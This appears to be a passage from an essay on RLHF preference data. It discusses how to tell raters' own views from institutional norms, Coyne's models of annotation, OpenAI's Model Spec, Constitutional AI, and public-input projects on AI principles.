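Researchers can set limits on v without measuring w. Our rater chooses A 69 percent of the time under the ordinary wording, with w = 0.6. Under a wording that stresses her own taste, w might fall to 0.2, and she would choose A 40 percent of the time. The researcher sees only that the log-odds fell from 0.8 to −0.4. Since the model is a straight line from v (at w = 0) to n (at w = 1), and the second wording lowers w, the rater's own leaning must be −0.4 or lower and the norm must be 0.8 or higher. The rater therefore prefers the reticent answer, although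 she usually chooses the frank one under the ordinary wording.

This result depends on the new wording lowering w and changing nothing else. If a rater has no settled view and forms one while reading the question, the wording may also change v. When each condition uses different people, the researcher must also assume that the norm pulls everyone in the same direction. If some raters think the company likes frank answers and others think it likes reticent ones, their shifts partly cancel, and the limits no longer hold for the group.

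Payment can serve the same purpose. Half the raters could receive fixed pay and the other half a bonus for matching others, the incentive Krupka and Weber used to measure norms. The bonus should raise w, so the direction in which answers shift under it shows the direction of the norm. But fixed pay may also reduce effort. If 30 percent of our rater's clicks became random under fixed pay, she would choose A 63 percent of the time instead of 69. The drop would look like a fall in the norm's influence, w, from 0.6 to about 0.52, although she was only less attentive.

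Including some pairs in which one answer is clearly better helps to detect random clicking. On those pairs, the rater's own view and the norm agree, so changing w should barely affect her choices. If she picks the better answer 95 percent of the time with the bonus and 82 percent without it, the difference comes from random clicking, and the researcher can correct the results from the contested pairs for it.

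Third, researchers could vary anonymity. Some raters would work under an account tied to their approval rating, and others would submit labels that the requester couldn't trace to them. Anonymous raters risk less by giving an unpopular answer, but they also risk less by answering carelessly, so this design needs the clear pairs too. The raters must also believe the promise of anonymity, which is hard to ensure on a platform that has to know whom to pay. Anonymity removes only the fear of consequences, so a rater who follows the guidelines because she thinks that is her job will still follow them, and the researcher may mistake her unchanged answers for sincere ones.

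### Finding the features that predict choices

All these designs require new data, but researchers can also search existing datasets for features of answers that predict raters' choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A second program, a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe each difference using a few of 32 features. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature with a description such as "uses emojis".

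The last step relates the features to the choices with a formula much like Bradley-Terry's:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·x)

Here z measures how much more of the feature answer A has, x is the difference in length, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. β is the feature's influence with length held constant. Across seven datasets, with about four features active per pair, the features alone predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766.

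The results differ sharply between datasets. The table shows how much a feature changed an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | Goes along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
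| LMArena (a public website for comparing chatbots) | Refuses the user's request | −31% |

These features could reflect values or norms. If a feature changes a rater's own leaning by a and the norm she perceives by b, the method estimates

β = (1 − w)a + wb

Even when a single feature of a reply predicts raters' choices, it can be unclear whether the raters valued that feature or followed a norm. Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful of two replies in part of that project, so the preference against harmful replies in the dataset partly reflects the task they were given. LMArena users weren't following Anthropic's instructions, which might explain why their votes showed the opposite preference on refusals. But the two groups also differed in who they were and what they asked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions. Movva and colleagues note that they can't be sure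 the features cause people's choices at all.

Knowing the features makes the problem easier, because a researcher can look for ones the norm doesn't cover. If the guidelines don't mention emojis and raters don't think anyone cares about them, b is zero and β has the same sign as the raters' own taste. This assumption is hard to verify, since a rater may believe the company dislikes emojis even without a rule about them. Researchers can also use changes in the guidelines. If a requester adds a rule against emojis and their influence on raters' choices drops the next week, raters were giving the norm some weight, provided that the raters, prompts and models stayed the same.

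Community Alignment, one of the datasets Movva and colleagues studied, includes raters' written explanations of their choices. An AI judge compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features the researchers' method had found. At least one feature active in the pair of answers matched 60 percent of the explanations, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the features often capture what raters noticed. But a rater who writes that she chose an answer because it stayed neutral may like neutrality herself or may think the task requires it.

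The method also can't detect a value if the answers being compared don't differ on it. Community Alignment and PRISM gave people the same instruction for starting conversations about values, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers with diverse values, and these varied more in substance, such as whether they stressed environmental concerns. If both answers to every prompt are equally secular, the labels can't show how raters feel about religion, even if every rater rates sincerely.

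## Whether preference data speak for the raters or for the institution

When a rater picks the reticent answer to the voting-age question because her guidelines favor it, her label is poor evidence of what she thinks. That is a defect only if the requester wanted her own view. The same label would suit a company that asked her to apply its policy, but not one that tells the public its chatbot learned "human preferences" from her.

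### Three jobs a rater might be doing

Companies seldom make clear which job they are giving raters, according to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. He describes three possibilities.

In what he calls extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who can't judge every answer themselves. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would. If the designers believe she got an item wrong, they have no reason to let her answer stand.

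In the evidence model, raters tell the designers something the designers didn't know. It may be a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. A designer who disagrees with the raters has a reason to change her mind, as a doctor would if a colleague read the same scan differently.

In the authority model, the raters' standing gives designers a reason to act on their decision even if it doesn't persuade them. Coyne accepts that a lone rater has no such standing. He thinks a group could acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions, and he compares it to a "mini-legislature". One objection is that the company recruits the raters and writes the questions, so they can't be independent of it. Coyne replies that governments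 also set up agencies and then leave them to decide.

Suppose the designers want a reticent answer on the voting age, but 70 percent of a representative sample choose the frank one. Under extension, the sample got it wrong and the designers can discard its labels. Under the evidence model, the designers have learned what most people want, and they can weigh that against other concerns, such as the risk of influencing elections. Under the authority model, the chatbot should give the frank answer unless the designers had excluded that choice from what the sample could decide.

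Raters should follow the norm completely when their job is to extend the designers' views to new cases, provided they perceive those views correctly, and should ignore it when they are consulted for their own opinions. When the guidelines in the two-motive example favored the frank answer instead, the rater chose it 69 percent of the time. She would have chosen it 88 percent of the time if she had followed only the norm and 27 percent if she had followed only her own taste, so her labels measured neither accurately.

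### How the job changes the design of a project

Coyne works out what each model implies for the main decisions in a labeling project.

| Rater's job | Whom to choose | Sort of question to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold questions and agreement among raters | One label per item is usually enough |
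| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | One label per item is usually enough |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

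As with descriptive labeling, a low kappa in a sample of the public may show only that the public is divided. For the authority model, Coyne treats majority rule as a question of fairness. Majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can expect to win others.

Some combinations, such as authority with extension, are contradictory. If a company picks raters who agree with its designers, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they deviate, it removes the independence that would give their decisions any standing. In the invented screening test described earlier, applicants favored frankness 60 to 40, but the raters hired from that group favored reticence 39 to 31. Calling those raters representative would claim a mandate that the applicants as a group would not have given.

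Extension and evidence about facts also tend to conflict, since what the designers believe can differ from what is true. Coyne allows an exception when designers want to follow something outside themselves. If their policy is to respect whatever a community finds offensive, a rater carries out their wishes by thinking about what that community finds offensive.

Authority and evidence are easier to reconcile. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people can have two reasons to comply with a jury's verdict: juries tend to find the truth, and courts choose jurors at random.

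### Three ways a project can go wrong

Coyne uses these distinctions to criticize existing projects. He calls the most general fault self-defeat, in which parts of a project undermine one another. His examples from the leading laboratories are minor. Anthropic chose workers for the quality of their conversations, then discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which diluted their judgment with the researchers'. OpenAI hired contractors who agreed with its researchers but also asked them which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, as if they were sources of knowledge. The OpenAI example may be unfair, because if the researchers wanted the model to respect what different groups find offensive, contractors who know those groups serve that purpose, and the case falls under Coyne's own exception.

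He calls it fragmentation when instructions don't tell raters which job they have. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor could read that as a question about company policy, community standards or her own sense of those words. Suppose 100 raters judge the voting-age pair. Forty ask what the company wants, and 90 percent of them pick the reticent answer. Thirty ask what most people would want, and 80 percent of them pick the frank answer. The last thirty follow their own taste, and 70 percent of them pick the frank answer. That gives 36 + 6 + 9 = 51 labels for the reticent answer and 49 for the frank one. A reward model would learn that people are almost indifferent, although each group clearly favored one answer.

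Coyne suspects that fragmentation partly explains low agreement in preference data, but he worked from published descriptions of projects and didn't study raters. The fieldwork in outsourcing firms suggests another outcome. When the Buenos Aires team had to classify vehicles without instructions, its members talked and settled on a single guess about the client. Vague instructions may therefore produce fragmentation among people who work alone and an accidental form of extension among people who can confer or who lose pay for standing out.

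That accidental extension can lead to misattribution, which Coyne considers particularly serious. Misattribution occurs when a company describes its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public but steers them toward its own view. If the chatbot later causes harm, the raters seem partly responsible, even though the company kept most of the control.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a method to suit each one. He would leave style mostly to the designers, since there is no factual answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Questions about offensiveness call for evidence about community standards, and questions about medical doses call for factual evidence. He would have a representative body decide politically contested questions, such as whether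 a chatbot should name the winner of the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

The election example is the hardest to accept. Coyne acknowledges there is a fact about who won, but argues that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. On this view, a representative sample could vote for a chatbot that withholds a true and important fact. He says the group's discretion need not be unlimited, but someone has to set the limits, and in practice that would probably be the company. His proposal also leaves open how to weigh the separate questions when they conflict.

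### The case for recording an institution's standard

One reason to openly treat preference data as a record of an institution's standard is that people can read a written standard and object to it. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model, however capable, can't work out the right behavior from a goal such as "be helpful and safe", because the goal doesn't determine which tradeoffs to make. If that goal were the only rule, the model would decide which requests to refuse, and people would have no way to debate which ones it should.

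The Spec also shows whose standard it is. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Its opening section lists maintaining "OpenAI's license to operate" as one of its goals. Readers can therefore see that the company's interests are part of the standard, which they could not learn from a file of chosen and rejected answers.

Outsiders can also notice when a written standard changes. In 2025, the Spec covered subjective traits such as empathy and "rational optimism" as well as safety rules, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance and reorganized the document around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and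 transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and objected to the removal of passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he didn't regard as matters of style. He probably couldn't have made this comparison if OpenAI had only changed its instructions to raters.

A company can also test a model against a written standard. OpenAI found that its older model GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. OpenAI cautions that judging older models by newer rules slightly exaggerates the improvement.

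Letting raters' own values decide has an obvious weakness, because nobody chose these raters to speak for anyone. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the people who steer chatbots are often a few US crowdworkers or whichever internet users happen to take part. It is hard to see why millions of users should get frank answers about the voting age because 28 well-educated contractors prefer them. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company, so there is no dispute over whether the raters were to blame when a chatbot does harm.

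Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, whatever the individuals involved prefer. A court interpreter, for example, should translate what the witness said even if everyone in the room, including her, would enjoy a livelier version. On this view, raters who judge whether an answer is harmless are applying a standard, and they do the task properly when they set their own tastes aside. A machine can then learn an approximation of the standard from their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore consider it a misconception that RLHF recovers a reward function that already exists in somebody's head.

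The argument is strongest for narrow roles. People had views about good translation long before any company sold a translation program, so an outsider can tell the company that its standard is wrong. For a general-purpose chatbot, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of an assistant, but that ideal is much less settled. A good assistant to a newspaper editor might give a blunt opinion on the voting age, while a good assistant at a public library would probably decline. Even if a chatbot should be judged by the standards of its role, it remains open what those standards are and whether the company selling it should write them.

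### What the phrase "human preferences" can hide

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues raise a different concern, that the field's language conceals who made these decisions. They argue that "alignment" is what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an "empty signifier", a word that many groups can support because it has no fixed meaning, and that gives power to whoever supplies one. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but to build a dataset, someone has to choose which behaviors count and who decides what they mean.

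A preference-data project can ask raters a broad question, such as which answer is better, or ask about a named quality, such as honesty. It can then define its terms in detail (prescriptive labeling) or leave them to the raters (descriptive labeling). A project's public description often reveals only the first choice. One project on summarizing books described its goal as quality, but its guidelines told raters that "Present tense should be preferred". Someone who heard only that people preferred its summaries would assume the preference reflected readers' tastes, not a rule about verb tense. Another project asked raters which outputs they preferred, but first gave them detailed instructions and example comparisons that the researchers had already labeled.

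"Helpful" and "harmless" are more specific than "alignment", but projects often leave them undefined too, or define them in documents that outsiders never see. A user who reads that raters found a chatbot helpful can't tell whether the raters used their own definition of the word or the project's.

Undefined words don't always cause trouble. Kirk and colleagues quote an eighteenth-century Polish dictionary whose entry for "horse" said that everyone can see what a horse is. Similarly, raters don't need a long definition to judge which of two answers is shorter, and most will assume without instructions that a chatbot shouldn't try to harm life or property. Undefined words cause trouble mainly in contested cases, where each reading of "harmless" favors somebody's politics or culture. Kirk and colleagues warn that imposing a norm may be even more dangerous when the norm is disguised, because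 a project that lets raters decide appears to reflect the public's views even if the raters are a small and unusual group.

Kirk and colleagues object mainly to secrecy, which leaves room for institutional standards. They don't recommend one kind of dataset over another, and they praise the InstructGPT paper for naming the researchers, the labelers and OpenAI as sources of the preferences it recorded. Publishing a standard therefore answers much, but not all, of their complaint. OpenAI's Model Spec is public, but it describes the finished model, and OpenAI says it isn't a full account of the model's training or of "every internal policy distinction". The instructions given to raters may be more detailed, or out of date.

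Publishing the Spec also doesn't give a company the right to decide. Coyne points out that extension gives a few designers the power to decide, which risks elitism and paternalism. A user who reads the Spec and disagrees with its treatment of politics can complain or leave, but the people who wrote it can ignore the complaint.

### When an AI model applies the principles

Companies can also train chatbots on a language model's judgments instead of raters' choices. In Constitutional AI, the approach associated with Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model judges chatbot answers against them. This removes many of the pressures on raters, since a model doesn't need to maintain an approval rate or agree with colleagues.

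Whose norm the labels record now depends on both who writes the principles and who interprets them. Coyne sees writing fairly specific principles as extension, since the designers put their own preferences into the text. The model then interprets the principles using what it learned in training about words such as "harmful", which may reflect moral reasoning, community standards or a mixture. Coyne notes that the same combination would often be incoherent in ordinary RLHF.

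Vague principles cause the same difficulty as vague guidelines. Kirk and colleagues found that one of the first instructions Anthropic's researchers wrote for this method asked the model to identify anything "harmful, unethical, or socially biased" in a reply, without defining those words. Raters may also still have an influence. OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to its Spec, and acknowledged that earlier training on data related to human preferences had probably affected how that model interpreted the rules. If the raters behind those data were following older guidelines, their interpretation of those guidelines would help determine what the Spec means in practice.

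An AI judge makes it easier to separate a norm from a prior leaning, because a researcher can have the same model judge the same pair with and without the written principles. A human rater can't forget her guidelines for a second attempt. The model's judgment without the principles would still reflect its training, so it wouldn't be a neutral baseline, but the difference between the two judgments would show how much the written text contributed. Running the test on several models would show how much that contribution depends on the model.

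The latest Spec still leaves much to interpretation on the voting-age question. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has described herself as a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless she has explicitly asked for a partisan view. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the general rule that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one. The user in the voting-age example explicitly wrote "Don't give me both sides", but she asked what the chatbot honestly thinks and didn't ask it to argue for either side. The two rules alone don't determine whether that counts as asking for a partisan view.

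OpenAI and Anthropic have approached this gap differently. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, and OpenAI wants any reader to be able to write an answer that other readers would recognize as following or breaking the Spec. A description of good character may help more in a situation that no rule anticipated, but two readers could disagree about whether an answer violates it. Rules need hard examples to be useful, and Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do when the five values conflict.

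Inverse Constitutional AI, a related method that Coyne mentions briefly, works in the opposite direction, using a language model to extract principles from labels that people have already produced. If the raters were following guidelines, the model would presumably recover something close to those guidelines. Presenting the result as the principles behind human preferences would then attribute the company's rules to the raters.

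### Asking the public about the principles

A company that writes the principles can also ask other people what they should be. Anthropic tried this with a roughly representative sample of 1,000 US adults, who contributed principles for an AI constitution through an online platform (Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2023). In a 2024 paper also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the whole process, from choosing the population to training and evaluating a model. They start from the view that developers shouldn't be the only ones who decide how language models behave.

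Coyne thinks this method probably combines authority with evidence, because the model extends the judgment of a representative body instead of its designers' judgment. The method comes closer than ordinary labeling to giving the public a say, because participants proposed the rules themselves. Anthropic concluded that public input can reveal blind spots and make "meaningful and positive differences" in a model's behavior. But deciding which differences are positive also requires a standard, and a sample of US adults can't represent users in other countries.

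OpenAI recruited a more international group for *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. In an early round of pilot studies, around 1,000 people had reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI said the results led to some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

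Without having read the Spec, each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the ideal answer, and ranked four responses to each by personal preference. The AI ranker described above ranked the same responses according to the Spec. This is close to a design that would separate a rater's own view from a norm, except that a model, rather than the rater, applied the norm.

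People agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree on half of them, so 80 percent is well above chance. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may come from the ranker's training on preference data rather than from the Spec.

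The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants, and a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of priority. The entry for September 12, 2025 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) credits the exercise with several improvements to the text. One adopted change clarified the rules on political content for broad audiences, according to OwnYourAI, a vendor's website. LLMBase, another secondary site, reports that OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow tailored political content and postponed one on erotica that participants had supported.

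In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the participants as a source of evidence and kept the authority for itself. It had a reasonable case for this because participants judged single answers and weren't asked to consider what would happen if millions of people received tailored political persuasion. But Coyne thinks a representative body's claim to decide is strongest for political content, which is also one of the areas where participants and the Spec disagreed most. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations, partly because people may find its automated steps hard to interpret. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether participants would have recognized the proposals as their own.
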